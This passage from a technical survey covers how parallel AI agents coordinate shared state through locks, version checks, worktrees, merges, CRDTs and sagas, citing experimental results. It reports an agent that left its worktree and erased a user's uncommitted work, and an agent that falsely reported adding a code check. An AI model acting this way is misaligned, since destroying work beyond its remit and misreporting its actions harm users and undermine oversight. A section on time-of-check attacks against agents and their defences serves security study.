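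Two agents with different tasks could still edit the same lines of code, because claiming a task doesn't reserve any files. Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent but that Claude could resolve them. He doesn't say how many there were or whether any resolution silently dropped another agent's change. Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests. His account doesn't show whether collisions between agents contributed to the breakage.

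The agents collided more seriously when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. While the compiler was failing many separate tests, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single large task, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, which made them no more useful than one agent.

Carlini solved this by dividing the work better. His new test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest, which was most of the kernel, with GCC, an established compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the selected files. If it failed, the program could narrow the search by giving some of those files back to GCC. Each agent could then find and fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents had to search for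 those pairs afterwards.

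## Checking versions before writing, and retrying

Agents can also share a file or record without locking it if the program storing it rejects any write based on an outdated copy. Cursor tried this approach, called optimistic concurrency control, for its coordination file after giving up locks.

### From reading to committing

In the classical form that Lyu and colleagues summarise, a transaction goes through four steps:

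1. It reads without taking locks, and the system records what it read.
2. It does its work and puts its writes in a private buffer, where other transactions can't see them.
3. When it tries to commit, the system checks whether another transaction has overwritten anything it read.
4. If nothing has changed, the system installs all the buffered writes at once. Otherwise it discards them and the transaction starts again.

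A version number that rises with every write makes the check simple. Here are the two withdrawals again, with the record starting at version 7:

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | reads 100, version 7 | | 100, version 7 |
| 0:20 | | reads 100, version 7 | 100, version 7 |
| 2:00 | writes 70 if the version is still 7 | | 70, version 8 |
| 2:40 | | tries to write 50 if the version is still 7, and fails | 70, version 8 |
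| 2:45 | | reads 70, version 8 | 70, version 8 |
| 4:30 | | writes 20 if the version is still 8 | 20, version 9 |

The record ends at 20, as it should, and B has spent more than two minutes on an answer it couldn't use.

The store must compare the versions and write the new value in one indivisible step. If B checked the version in one call and wrote in another, A could write between the two calls. A store can use a lock for this step, but it holds the lock only for the comparison and the write, not during inference.

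HTTP has supported this kind of check since 1999, as Khan (2026) points out in *S-Bus*. A client can send back the version identifier it last received, called an ETag, and the server can refuse the write if the resource has changed.

### Premises outside the file being written

Checking the version of the item being written prevents lost updates but not write skew. In the hospital example, one program changes Alice's row and the other changes Bob's. Neither row's version has changed when its program writes to it, so both writes succeed and nobody is on call. If each program also had to check the version of the other row it had read, the second write would fail.

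Stale reads get through in the same way. In an example from Khan, four agents work on a bug in the web framework Django. Two of them read `db_schema` at version 3, which describes a PostgreSQL database. A third agent then switches the schema to SQLite in version 4. The first two then write a migration script and a set of tests, each in an item that no other agent changes. An ETag check on either item would pass, even though both were written for the wrong database. The check has to cover the agent's *read set*, which is everything it has read.

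Searches count as reads, as they do in the precedence graph. The two agents that each added a one-hour task created new records, which had no earlier version to compare. Only a version number for the whole task list would have exposed the conflict.

The canary run has the same problem. The three deployments hadn't changed between when the repair agent listed them and when it restored their images, so checking each one's version would have found no conflict. But the list itself had changed, because it now included the canary. Checking the list's version would have forced the agent to look again and find the fourth faulty deployment. Database researchers call a record that appears after a search a *phantom*, and Khan counts phantoms among the faults that S-Bus doesn't prevent.

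### Reconstructing what an agent has read

A harness can't easily tell what a shell command reads, which also made the precedence graph hard to draw. Lyu and colleagues add that a command to a Kubernetes cluster can cause the cluster's control software to make further changes. Their system therefore requires whoever registers a tool to declare what the tool reads and writes.

S-Bus, a server that stores shared text as separate items, avoids such declarations by logging which version of each item it delivers to each agent. Agents fetch and change the items over HTTP. When an agent commits a change, the server compares the log with the current versions and rejects the change if another item the agent fetched has since been updated. It also checks the version of the item being written.

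Khan defines a *structural race condition* as a history in which two agents read the same version of an item, each generate a change, and both commit against that version without rereading the item after the first commit. Software can detect this from the log without judging what the text means. The definition covers only conflicts over a single item, but S-Bus also rejects the stale `db_schema` case.

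Khan tested the design with a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of steps in a simplified system. With three agents, the checker explored 20,763,484 distinct states and found no violation. This supports the algorithm but doesn't prove that the server's code implements it correctly.

Khan also compared S-Bus with PostgreSQL and Redis under heavy competition for the same items. Of 472,750 attempted commits across the three systems, 427,308 failed because of conflicts, and no system accepted a corrupt commit. Since all three were equally safe, Khan concludes that the advantage of S-Bus is convenience for agents rather than better concurrency control.

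The log can miss information that an agent didn't fetch itself. For example, if a parent acts on a subagent's summary, the log records the subagent's reads and not the parent's.

Khan measured *hidden reads* by GPT-4o-mini agents on tasks derived from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and found that 95,022 of 128,622 reads (74 percent) were hidden. But the paper describes hidden reads in two ways. In one description, a read is hidden if the agent didn't fetch the item during the same step. An item fetched at step 5 and used again at step 12 would then count as hidden, even though its version is still in the log and the server still checks it. In the other, a read is hidden if the agent hadn't fetched the item at any point in the session, which would be a much more serious gap.

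The first description fits better with another of Khan's experiments, in which the log contained 99.8 percent of the items that agents reported using over a session. That figure is too favourable, because a human annotator judged that about half of the uses in a sample of these reports weren't genuine. Khan's corrected estimate is that the log covers less than 70 percent of real dependencies. So neither 74 nor 99.8 percent reliably measures how much S-Bus misses or covers.

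### Whether a rejection improves the result

A rejection helps only if the model reconsiders its answer. Khan tried a program that looked for references to shared items in an agent's output and fetched those items again, but didn't make the model regenerate the output. The log then contained the current versions, so the commits passed the check, but the final state was as corrupt as without any protection.

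In a more ordinary test, four agents designed the parts of a data pipeline, and each read the others' parts. Without the check, 590 of 639 commits relied on a version that had since changed. With the check, none of the 638 accepted commits did, but there were about 15 rejections in a trial of 16 commits. Khan didn't measure whether the 590 outdated commits would have made the designs worse.

A separate experiment suggests that outdated context may often be harmless when each agent writes its own item. A language model judged all 600 results coherent, whether or not S-Bus had enforced the check. The check did harm when four agents wrote to the same item. The judge found contradictions in all 90 results with the check and in 77 of 90 without it. Most changes disappeared without the check, but more survived with it, including one agent's instruction to hold 65 percent in equities and another's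 to hold 60 percent. Khan recommends that agents take turns on such tasks. The comparison is tentative because no human had validated the judge's coherence ratings.

### Rejecting an edit while keeping the context

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, apply the same principle to ordinary code files. In their system, STORM, a manager agent assigns separate files to several engineer agents, which all work in one directory. Every file has a version number, and STORM records the version of each file an engineer reads. It accepts a write only if

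v_read(g) = v_now(g) for every file g that the engineer has read.

STORM may therefore reject an engineer's edit to `client.py` because `api.py` has changed. It returns the current text of `client.py`, a list of other files that are out of date, and, if `client.py` itself has changed, the differences. The engineer keeps its context and can often revise a single edit, whereas classical optimistic control would make it restart the whole task.

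The researchers tested STORM on 16 Python repositories whose functions the agents had to fill in. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, results were as follows:

| Arrangement | Average share of tests passed per repository | Share of all tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| Four engineers in separate worktrees | 63.8% | 24.6% |
| Four engineers with STORM | 82.5% | 46.2% |
| Four engineers with STORM, without intent comments | 70.9% | 26.6% |

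The *intent comments* in the last row are notes that engineers leave in the code to explain what each block is for. They accounted for most of STORM's lead over worktrees, so the version check alone contributed much less than the main result suggests. A single agent had a higher average per repository than STORM with the other two models tested, although STORM passed more tests overall.

Engineers can bypass STORM's check by writing files through the shell, and STORM detects such changes only afterwards. It also treats edits to two unrelated functions in one file as a conflict, which can turn a widely shared file into a bottleneck. Tracking smaller pieces of a file would reduce these false alarms, but the pieces are harder to track because line positions shift after every edit.

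Edits may not work together even when every accepted edit starts from current files. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that many failures in STORM's runs arose after the version check had accepted the writes.

### Evidence, policy and permission

An action can also become invalid when no file or database row has changed. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that orders supplies after reading the stock level, a vendor's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. While the agent is working, the issuer revokes the certificate. The certificate no longer justifies the order, but a comparison of its contents would miss this because the text is unchanged. The manager could also withdraw the approval while the agent's database account still has permission to write.

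He and Yu build on *Mnemosyne*, in which Chang, Geng and Chang (2026) check generated actions before execution because an action can be valid in form but outdated. Such a check covers only the conditions in its rules, so He and Yu have trusted software record all the data, evidence, policies and approvals that the model sees. They also require protection against changes to last until the order is durably stored, or the issuer could revoke the certificate just after the check.

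They offer two guarantees. The strict one requires everything the model relied on to be unchanged at the moment the action takes effect. The weaker one allows some inputs to have changed, as long as an approved rule accepts the action in the current circumstances. Suppose the agent decides to order 40 units when the stock is 10, and the stock falls to 8 before the order takes effect. The strict guarantee would block the order. The weaker one could allow it if the rule required only that the stock stay below the warehouse's capacity.

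The weaker guarantee avoids some unnecessary retries, but someone has to write a rule that captures what matters. In He and Yu's tests of their own prototype, it prevented every fault they introduced across 28 test histories and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit. That time is negligible compared with minutes of inference, but it excludes the inference an agent must repeat after a rejection.

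### The cost of starting again

Suppose every attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others. The agent always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of attempts is

1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p).

With p at 10 percent, the agent needs 1.1 attempts on average. With p at 90 percent, it needs ten.

For agents, p depends on how long an attempt takes. If other agents change something in the read set at rate λ and an attempt lasts T, then p = 1 − e^(−λT), as before. The expected number of attempts is therefore e^(λT), so doubling the length of a task squares it. With one relevant change every five minutes on average, the figures are:

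| Length of one attempt | Expected attempts | Expected total time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1.8 | 5.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 7.4 | 74 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 55 | 18 hours |

Reading more items makes this worse because each one adds to λ. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, since an agent can usually repeat a task faster than it did it the first time. But Lyu and colleagues also found that full restarts on conflict-heavy tasks took longer than running the agents in sequence.

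Committing work in smaller pieces reduces the time lost to retries. If the agent could split the 20-minute task into four five-minute pieces and commit each separately, the expected total time would fall from 18 hours to about 54 minutes. The agent would lose some protection, though, because a change made while it worked on the second piece could invalidate the first, which it had already committed.

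Small commits also let other agents see unfinished work. Starting again after a failed check isn't enough on a live cluster, because no private buffer can hold changes back and the earlier ones are already in place.

Khan measured the cost when four agents competed for one item. With the check, the agents kept all 40 intended contributions but took a median of 131 seconds. Letting the last write win took 38 seconds and kept ten. Larger groups had more conflicts in a related load test:

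| Agents writing to one item | Attempts rejected | Expected attempts | Tries needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.6% | 3.1 | 8 |
| 8 | 79.0% | 4.8 | 13 |
| 16 | 86.9% | 7.6 | 22 |

The last two columns assume that attempts are independent. On that assumption, S-Bus's default limit of five tries would give an agent in the group of 16 only an even chance of succeeding. Khan warns that real conflicts tend to come in bursts, so agents may need at least twice as many tries as the formula gives.

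### Livelock and switching to locks

In the withdrawal example, B's write failed because A's had succeeded, so the group made progress. But an agent with a long task can keep losing to agents with short ones, which is called *starvation*. In a *livelock*, all the agents stay busy but none finishes. Suppose one agent adapts a client to an interface while another adapts the interface to the client. Each accepted edit makes the other agent's plan outdated. Neither agent is waiting for a lock, so a search for deadlocks would find nothing.

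For an agent that has used up its tries, Khan recommends waiting longer after each failure and then starting a fresh session. When STORM rejects an agent's write, it briefly reserves the file for that agent. This is in effect a short lock, which gives the agent time to revise its edit before another agent changes the file again.

Combining locks and version checks makes sense because each works better under different conditions. Suppose two agents each need the same record for time T. With a fair lock, an agent waits at most T. With version checks, it loses an average of T × p/(1 − p) to failed attempts, where p is the chance that an attempt fails. That is T/9 if p is 10 percent but 9T if p is 90 percent. The lock always wastes less time once p exceeds one half. Waiting also uses no inference, while each failed attempt uses inference that must be paid for.

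Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose adaptive concurrency control in *ATCC* for long agent transactions whose behaviour the database can't predict. According to He and Yu, ATCC adapts optimistic and lock-based control to such transactions. It runs inside a database, and the published code, iDC-NEU's *ATCC*, is a modified version of openGauss. *ATM* distinguishes it on this basis from S-Bus, which covers state that agents access over HTTP.

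*OptiMA* (2025), a transaction framework for multi-agent systems, uses locks instead of optimistic control because optimistic methods abort many transactions and some actions can't be undone. That is a good reason to lock before sending a payment, but a weaker reason to lock before a file edit that the agent can revise.

### When someone changes the state on purpose

The conflicting changes so far have been accidental, but an attacker can also change something after an agent checks it and before the agent acts on it. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. For example, an agent might inspect a configuration file and find it harmless, then load a malicious version that the attacker has swapped in. The earlier formula doesn't apply here because an attacker doesn't act at random moments.

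Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how often agents' tasks leave room for such attacks. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a security benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools, and removed unsuitable ones, including those with only one tool call. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each of the remaining 66 tasks and judged that 56 contained a possible flaw, because a later call assumed that something read earlier hadn't changed. This count doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

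They then tested three defences with GPT-4o:

- *Rewriting the request*: A model rephrased the user's instructions to discourage risky sequences of calls. The number of plans with a possible flaw fell only from 55 to 53.
- *Monitoring the calls*: GPT-4o labelled pairs of tools as risky in advance, and a program stopped the agent before it completed such a pair. This detected 25 percent of the flaws in the benchmark's own sequences and 14 percent in the plans that the agent made.
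- *Fusing tools*: A combined tool performed the check and the action without returning to the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a flaw fell from 12 to 8 percent, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why the rate was only 12 percent before the defences, when 55 of the 66 plans had a possible flaw. The monitor performed poorly because it considered only the descriptions of the tools, although whether a pair is dangerous also depends on what the user asked for.

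Fusing tools was the most effective defence, but it works only if ordinary code can make the check, since the model no longer sees the result before the action. It also shortens the gap between check and action without closing it, so an attacker with an automated script may still be able to act within it. A service can close the gap by accepting the action only if the item still has the version that the agent checked. As with any other conditional write, the service must compare the versions and carry out the action in one indivisible step.

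That protection works only if the service supports such conditions and the attacker can't forge the version record. S-Bus assumes that agents report versions honestly. Khan plans to add signed requests, which would let the server detect tampering.

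## Separate copies and merging

Locks and version checks protect a single set of files that all the agents use. The alternative is to give each agent its own copy, as Cursor did for its workers, and merge the results later. Agents with separate copies can't overwrite each other's files or read each other's half-finished edits. But they also can't see each other's finished work, so their copies become more out of date until the merge.

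### What each kind of copy separates

Git stores a project as a series of *commits*, each a snapshot of its files, and a *branch* is a named line of commits. A worktree is an additional working directory with its own branch. According to Git's documentation, a worktree shares everything with the main repository except a few files, including the *index*, which holds the changes prepared for the next commit.

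A *container* runs programs with their own filesystem, processes and network on a shared machine. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines a *database branch* as a named, isolated copy of a database that can change independently while sharing its unchanged data with the original.

| Resource | Worktree | Container | Database branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working files | Separate | Separate, unless two containers use the same host directory | Shared |
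| Repository history | Shared | Separate if each container has its own clone | Shared |
| Network ports | Shared | Separate inside each container | Shared |
| Caches | Often shared | Separate, unless they come from the host | Often shared |
| Test database | Shared | Separate if each container runs its own | Separate |
| Credentials | Usually shared | Shared if each container receives the same ones | Usually shared |

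*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) calls worktrees the cornerstone of parallel agent work. Git creates a worktree almost instantly because it doesn't copy the history. But worktrees share parts of the repository, and those parts can still cause races. Emacs Redux's *working with git worktrees in magit* (2026) lists *stashes*, where Git keeps changes that someone has set aside, among the shared parts. If agent A stashes its edits to run a test and agent B stashes its own a moment later, A will get B's edits when it restores the latest stash. Creating several worktrees at once can also cause a race over the repository's shared settings, so it is safer for a harness to create them one at a time.

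Git also doesn't stop an agent from leaving its worktree. *Why AI coding agents still overwrite each other's work* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a Claude Code user who reported that an agent had left its worktree and reset the main directory, erasing about two days of uncommitted work. This is one unverified report, but any agent with an unrestricted shell could make the same mistake.

A worktree separates nothing outside the repository. In *AI agent collisions*, Hall (2026) warns that agents on separate branches may still share a development database, a staging environment and a cloud account, and recommends also giving them distinct ports. A shared port can make a test pass that should fail. Suppose agents A and B both have tests that expect a web server on port 3000, and A starts its server first. B's server can't start because the port is taken, but B's tests connect to A's server and pass,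 so B reports success for server code that never ran.

Containers solve the port problem because each has its own port 3000. But according to Popular AI, they are often configured with write access to a directory on the host, and two containers that share such a directory or a database can still overwrite each other's work.

Database systems use different methods to create a branch without copying all the data. Neon marks a position in the database's log of changes and shares all unchanged pages with the original. Dolt stores the data in a tree, so two versions can share their identical parts, and software can compare and merge them efficiently. Ang and colleagues found that Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. But Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Only some of the systems can merge branches.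 The tests covered a single task exploring alternatives with no other users, so they don't show how the systems handle several agents whose work has to be combined.

*Agentic Data Environments* (2026), which also describes BranchBench, reports that the designers of these systems expected people to create a few long-lived branches, and that many systems took seconds or minutes to create one. That delay hardly matters if each agent gets one branch for a long task, but it matters if an agent tries thousands of alternatives, each in its own branch. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) lists three options for an agent without branches: restoring a snapshot of the whole database, reconciling a scratch copy by hand or maintaining an undo log. Zeta-Lite itself is a small database that runs in a browser and lets an agent merge a branch with one command.

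### Two writers on one index

Agents in a single directory can interfere with each other even if they never edit the same file, because they share the Git index. Running `git add` stages a file in the index, and an ordinary `git commit` then records everything staged there, whichever agent staged it.

Mikhalev (2026), in *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, measured the effect with two scripts. In each round, both scripts started at the same moment in a new repository and tried to make 20 commits each. For every commit, a script created one new file in its own folder, added it and committed it. If a lock stopped a command, the script retried up to ten times. Mikhalev ran the test with both scripts in one directory and again with a worktree for each:

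| Result in one directory | 10 rounds, no pause | 10 rounds, 200 ms pause | 50 rounds, no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Commits made | 382 | 333 | 1,876 |
| Commits containing the other script's file | 19 | 333 | 125 |
| Files missing from every commit | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With separate worktrees, every attempt produced a commit, no commit contained the other script's file, and no file was missing.

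The pause came between adding and committing. A likely sequence, with invented times, shows how it could affect every commit:

| Milliseconds | Script A | Script B | Waiting in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | adds a1 | | a1 |
| 50 | | adds b1 | a1, b1 |
| 200 | commits a1 and b1 | | nothing |
| 220 | adds a2 | | a2 |
| 250 | | commits a2 | nothing |
| 270 | | adds b2 | b2 |
| 420 | commits b2 | | nothing |

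From then on, each script commits the other's file under its own name. Nearly all the files still get committed, so the directory looks correct at the end. The damage appears later, when someone reverts A's commit to undo A's work and removes B's file instead.

The scripts committed continuously, which agents don't, so the percentages aren't rates for real sessions. An agent that adds and commits in one shell command resembles the runs without a pause, where 5 to 7 percent of commits contained the wrong file. If the agent uses two tool calls, the pause between them is likely to last seconds, but the other agent may not be committing at that moment. Mikhalev's scripts never merged their branches, so the zeros for worktrees apply only to work before a merge.

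### Clean merges that break the program

To merge two branches, Git compares each with their last common version. If only one branch changed a passage, Git takes that change. If both changed the same lines differently, it reports a conflict, and someone has to decide what the lines should be.

Suppose a program has a function `total()` in `prices.py`. Agent A renames it to `net_total()`, searches for every call and updates the only one it finds, in `checkout.py`. Meanwhile, agent B writes a new file, `invoice.py`, that calls the function by its old name.

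| File | Common version | A's branch | B's branch | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `prices.py` | defines `total()` | defines `net_total()` | defines `total()` | defines `net_total()` |
| `checkout.py` | calls `total()` | calls `net_total()` | calls `total()` | calls `net_total()` |
| `invoice.py` | | | calls `total()` | calls `total()` |

The two branches changed different files, so Git merges them without a conflict. The tests pass on each branch, but after the merge `invoice.py` fails because `total()` no longer exists.

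Databases have the same weakness under *snapshot isolation*, where each transaction reads from a fixed copy and can commit only if no other transaction has changed the items it wrote. This allows write skew, as does a version check on only the item being written. Git applies a similar rule to lines of text, so it accepts this merge even though the precedence graph has the same cycle as the earlier example in which an agent searched for uses of `f_A` too early.

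*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) divides merge conflicts into three layers. Git detects *textual* conflicts. In a *build* conflict, the changes merge cleanly, but the result fails to compile or fails a code check. In a *semantic* conflict, the combined program passes those steps but behaves incorrectly. In a compiled language, the renamed function would cause a build conflict, while in Python the error might appear only when the program loads `invoice.py`.

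*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of a merge bug that never produces an error message. One agent adds a cache for prices and makes the existing update function clear it. Another agent, whose copy has no cache, adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. Each patch is correct in its own copy, but in the merged program the bulk update doesn't clear the cache. If a customer looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the next lookup still returns 100.

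Comparing lines also causes false alarms. *MergirafSemi* (2026) describes two developers adding unrelated methods at the same place in a class, which Git reports as a conflict. A tool that compares methods and classes instead of lines can avoid this, but if it merges each file separately, it would still miss the call in `invoice.py`.

### How often clean merges fail

Xia and colleagues tested how often patches that work separately fail when combined. They counted a failure only if a test passed with each patch alone and failed with both. Their first count was misleading because they had run only one task's tests on each separate patch but both tasks' tests on the combination. If a patch broke the other task's test by itself, the failure would look like interference. After they ran the same tests every time and discarded agents' changes to test files, almost all the apparent interference disappeared.

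In one experiment, agents redid 417 pairs of past changes to Django, each pair editing at least one common file. Only one of 834 runs showed interference. But in tasks constructed so that one patch changed a Django function and an agent wrote code that used it, 105 of 108 runs failed after a clean merge. An accurate description of the other patch prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs.

Neither figure is the rate for agents doing real work. The first is probably too low, because reviewers had already accepted the original changes and the researchers excluded pairs with textual conflicts (about 36 percent of the candidates in a typical batch). The second comes from tasks designed to fail. Xia and colleagues say a real estimate would need records of parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

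Testing the combined code is the obvious safeguard. Hall also recommends looking for changed defaults, duplicate implementations and database migrations whose order matters. But each merge changes the code that the next branch must work with, and a team that runs a ten-minute test suite after every merge can accept at most six branches an hour. Yang and colleagues also point out that conflicts appear only after the agents have spent expensive inference on incompatible assumptions.

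### Merging by a fixed rule

Software can merge some data automatically. LangGraph gives the parallel branches of a workflow the same state at the start of a step and combines their updates at the end. For each field, the developer can supply a *reducer*, a function that takes the existing value and an update and returns the new value. A reducer for a counter might add the update to the old count, while one for a list of findings might append it. Without a reducer, a new value replaces the old one, and LangGraph raises an error if two branches update the field in the same step.

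If r is the reducer, s the existing value, and a and b two updates, the order doesn't matter when

r(r(s, a), b) = r(r(s, b), a).

Adding numbers, taking a maximum and combining two sets all pass this test. Replacing a value fails it. Appending to a list also fails, strictly speaking, because the items end up in a different order, although none are lost.

If the agents withdrawing from the account with a balance of 100 submit −30 and −50 instead of new balances, a reducer can add the updates in either order and get 20. Addition doesn't prevent an overdraft, though, because whether one withdrawal is allowed can depend on whether the other has already happened. If the account starts at 60 and must not fall below zero, each agent sees that its own withdrawal is possible, both submit their updates, and the reducer correctly computes −20.

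*Conflict-free replicated data types* (CRDTs) extend this idea to copies that exchange updates continuously. Each agent changes its own copy without waiting for permission, and the data type's rules guarantee that all copies become identical once they have received the same updates. If two agents insert a line at the same place in a text, both lines remain, and an identifier on each edit determines their order.

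A CRDT needs a tie-breaking rule for operations that can't both take effect. If two agents set a field to different values, every copy keeps the same value and discards the other. All the copies agree, but the result may still be a lost update.

### CodeCRDT

In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) let up to five agents write code in a shared document of this kind. One agent laid out a program with placeholders for the missing parts, and the others claimed the placeholders and filled them in while watching each other's edits. Pugachev ran each of six small web programming tasks, such as a tic-tac-toe game and a registration form, 50 times with the work done in parallel and 50 times with it done in sequence. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025.

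Every document converged, and no merge needed manual repair. Parallel work was 21.1 percent faster for tic-tac-toe but 39.4 percent slower for a program that visualises algorithms, and 13.1 percent slower overall. On the three tasks where it was slower, the parallel agents wrote 82 to 189 percent more code, so it's hard to tell how much time coordination took. Both kinds of run used the same shared document, so the experiment doesn't compare CRDTs with Git or locks.

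Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimated that 5 to 10 percent had semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations or mismatched types. The paper also gives figures of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones. These can't be conflict rates, because both are higher than the overall rate. They could be shares of the conflicts found, since they add up to 100, but the paper doesn't explain them. The overall estimate is also very uncertain because it implies only three to six affected runs.

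The system for claiming placeholders has its own timing problem. An agent writes its name next to a placeholder, waits 50 milliseconds and starts work if its name is still there. Pugachev argues that two agents can't both claim the same placeholder, provided all copies have converged by the time of the check. But he reports that half of all updates take 50 milliseconds or more to arrive, and one in twenty takes at least 200 milliseconds. If another agent's winning claim arrives after the check, both agents fill in the same placeholder.

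### Worktrees against a shared directory

In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) directly tested whether separate copies help. In their system, CAID, a manager agent works out which parts of a project depend on others and assigns engineer agents the parts that are ready. Each engineer tests and commits its changes in its own Git worktree, and the manager merges the branch. If a merge causes a conflict, the engineer that made the commit brings the latest main branch into its worktree, resolves the conflict and resubmits the work.

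For comparison, the engineers worked in one directory, with instructions to edit separate files and not interfere with each other. Geng and Neubig used two benchmarks. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce a research paper, and GPT-5 mini scored the result. In Commit0-Lite, they implement Python libraries, which the researchers scored with the libraries' tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores were as follows:

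| Arrangement | PaperBench (two engineers) | Commit0-Lite (four engineers) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Several engineers in one directory | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Several engineers in separate worktrees | 63.3% | 59.1% |

The engineers in worktrees took slightly fewer steps than those in the shared directory, so extra work doesn't explain their better results. Geng and Neubig attribute the larger gap on PaperBench to the lack of a ready-made file structure. The manager had to infer a plan from the paper, and it was harder to keep the engineers' work separate through instructions alone.

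The three-point gap on Commit0-Lite is less certain because the manager's choices had a large effect. In two runs on the same library, CAID passed 8.7 and 34.3 percent of the tests. In the worse run, the manager never assigned anyone to a file that many tests needed. The shared directory in this experiment also had no version checks, so CAID's result supports isolation only over sharing without such checks. In the STORM experiments, engineers who shared a directory with version checks did better than engineers in worktrees.

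CAID took about 15 percent longer than a single agent on PaperBench and more than twice as long on Commit0-Lite, and cost about two and four times as much, respectively. The engineers worked in parallel, but their changes still had to enter the main branch one at a time. The Commit0-Lite score rose when Geng and Neubig went from two engineers to four, but fell when they went to eight.

### Copies joined only by messages

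*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gives agents less help. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, two agents add different features to the same starting code. They work in separate containers and can message each other at any time, but they have no manager and can't access each other's files. At the end, the researchers merge the two patches and run the tests for both features. A small model fixes trivial conflicts, such as differences in formatting, and the pair fails if any conflict remains.

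When agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 divided two features between them, they succeeded on about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that implemented both. Messaging each other didn't significantly improve the agents' success rate, although they spent up to 20 percent of their steps on it.

Textual conflicts were less common when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, occurring in 29.4 percent of those runs compared with 51.5 percent of the others. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines, but that wasn't enough to make the features work together. One pair divided the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

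Separate copies also made false claims hard to verify. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had relied on the claim and had no access to the branch. If the agents had used worktrees of one repository, the partner could have inspected any committed work through the shared history.

The tasks were designed to overlap, and the reference solutions conflict in 77.3 percent of them. Even two correct patches written separately would therefore usually need repair, but the agents had no chance to repair them after the merge. CAID's engineers did, which is one reason the two experiments can lead to such different conclusions about working in separate copies.

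In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline would be expected if each agent added a feature that had to pass. But if features passed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, three agents would have succeeded about 57 percent of the time and four agents about 47 percent.

All five models in CooperBench date from 2025, and newer models may keep their commitments more reliably. But the agents using GPT-5.5 still failed nearly all the constructed Django tasks, where nobody told them about the other change.

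### Systems that cannot be copied

A production cluster has only one live state, and a payment provider has one record of the money moved. An agent can try a change on a test cluster, but it must then repeat the change on the real one, where someone may have altered the same settings in the meantime. A branch of a production database has the same problem, because customers keep placing orders in the original. Testing commands on the branch and then running them on the live database is often simpler than merging the two sets of data.

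Private copies can cause mistakes in outside systems. Suppose two agents work on separate database branches, and both branches list invoice 88 as unpaid. Each agent charges the customer and marks the invoice as paid. The branches then merge cleanly because both contain the same new value, but the customer has paid twice. In a shared database, the second agent might have seen the first payment. An idempotency key based on the invoice number would have stopped the second charge, if the payment provider supported one.

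When agents can't have separate copies of a resource, Hall recommends allowing only one writer at a time and making the current owner visible. The writer's change may still turn out to be wrong, and it then needs a compensating action because there is no copy to discard.

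## Undoing actions and holding back those that cannot be undone

If an agent books a hotel and then finds that every flight is full, it has to compensate by cancelling the room, or the customer pays for a hotel in a city they can't reach. Chang and Geng (2025) point out in *SagaLLM* that separate agents may make the two bookings without ensuring that both succeed, and that a single agent may forget the hotel booking in a long conversation.

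### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a similar problem in databases, where some transactions last hours or days and cause the same delays and deadlocks as agents that hold locks during inference. It cites an analysis in which deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of the number of objects a transaction accesses, so doubling that number makes deadlocks 16 times as frequent.

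A *saga* is a long transaction divided into smaller ones, T1 to Tn. Each step commits on its own and releases its locks immediately. Each step also has a compensation, C1 for T1 and so on, although the last step may not need one. The system guarantees that it will run either

T1, T2, …, Tn

or, for some j smaller than n,

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

If T1 books the hotel, T2 the flight and T3 a car, the sequence is T1, C1 if the flight booking fails and T1, T2, C2, C1 if the car booking fails. The compensations run in reverse because a later step may depend on an earlier one. For example, a program that creates a folder and then a file in it has to delete the file before it can remove the empty folder.

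A program can limit how much of a saga is undone by setting a *save point* between steps. After a failure, the system compensates only the steps since the save point and continues from there. For example, if the save point comes after the hotel booking and the car booking fails, the system cancels the flight but keeps the room, and the agent can look for another combination of flight and car.

Sagas give up isolation, so dirty reads remain possible. Other programs can read the hotel booking before the saga has finished, and Garcia-Molina and Salem accept that one saga may read another's partial results.

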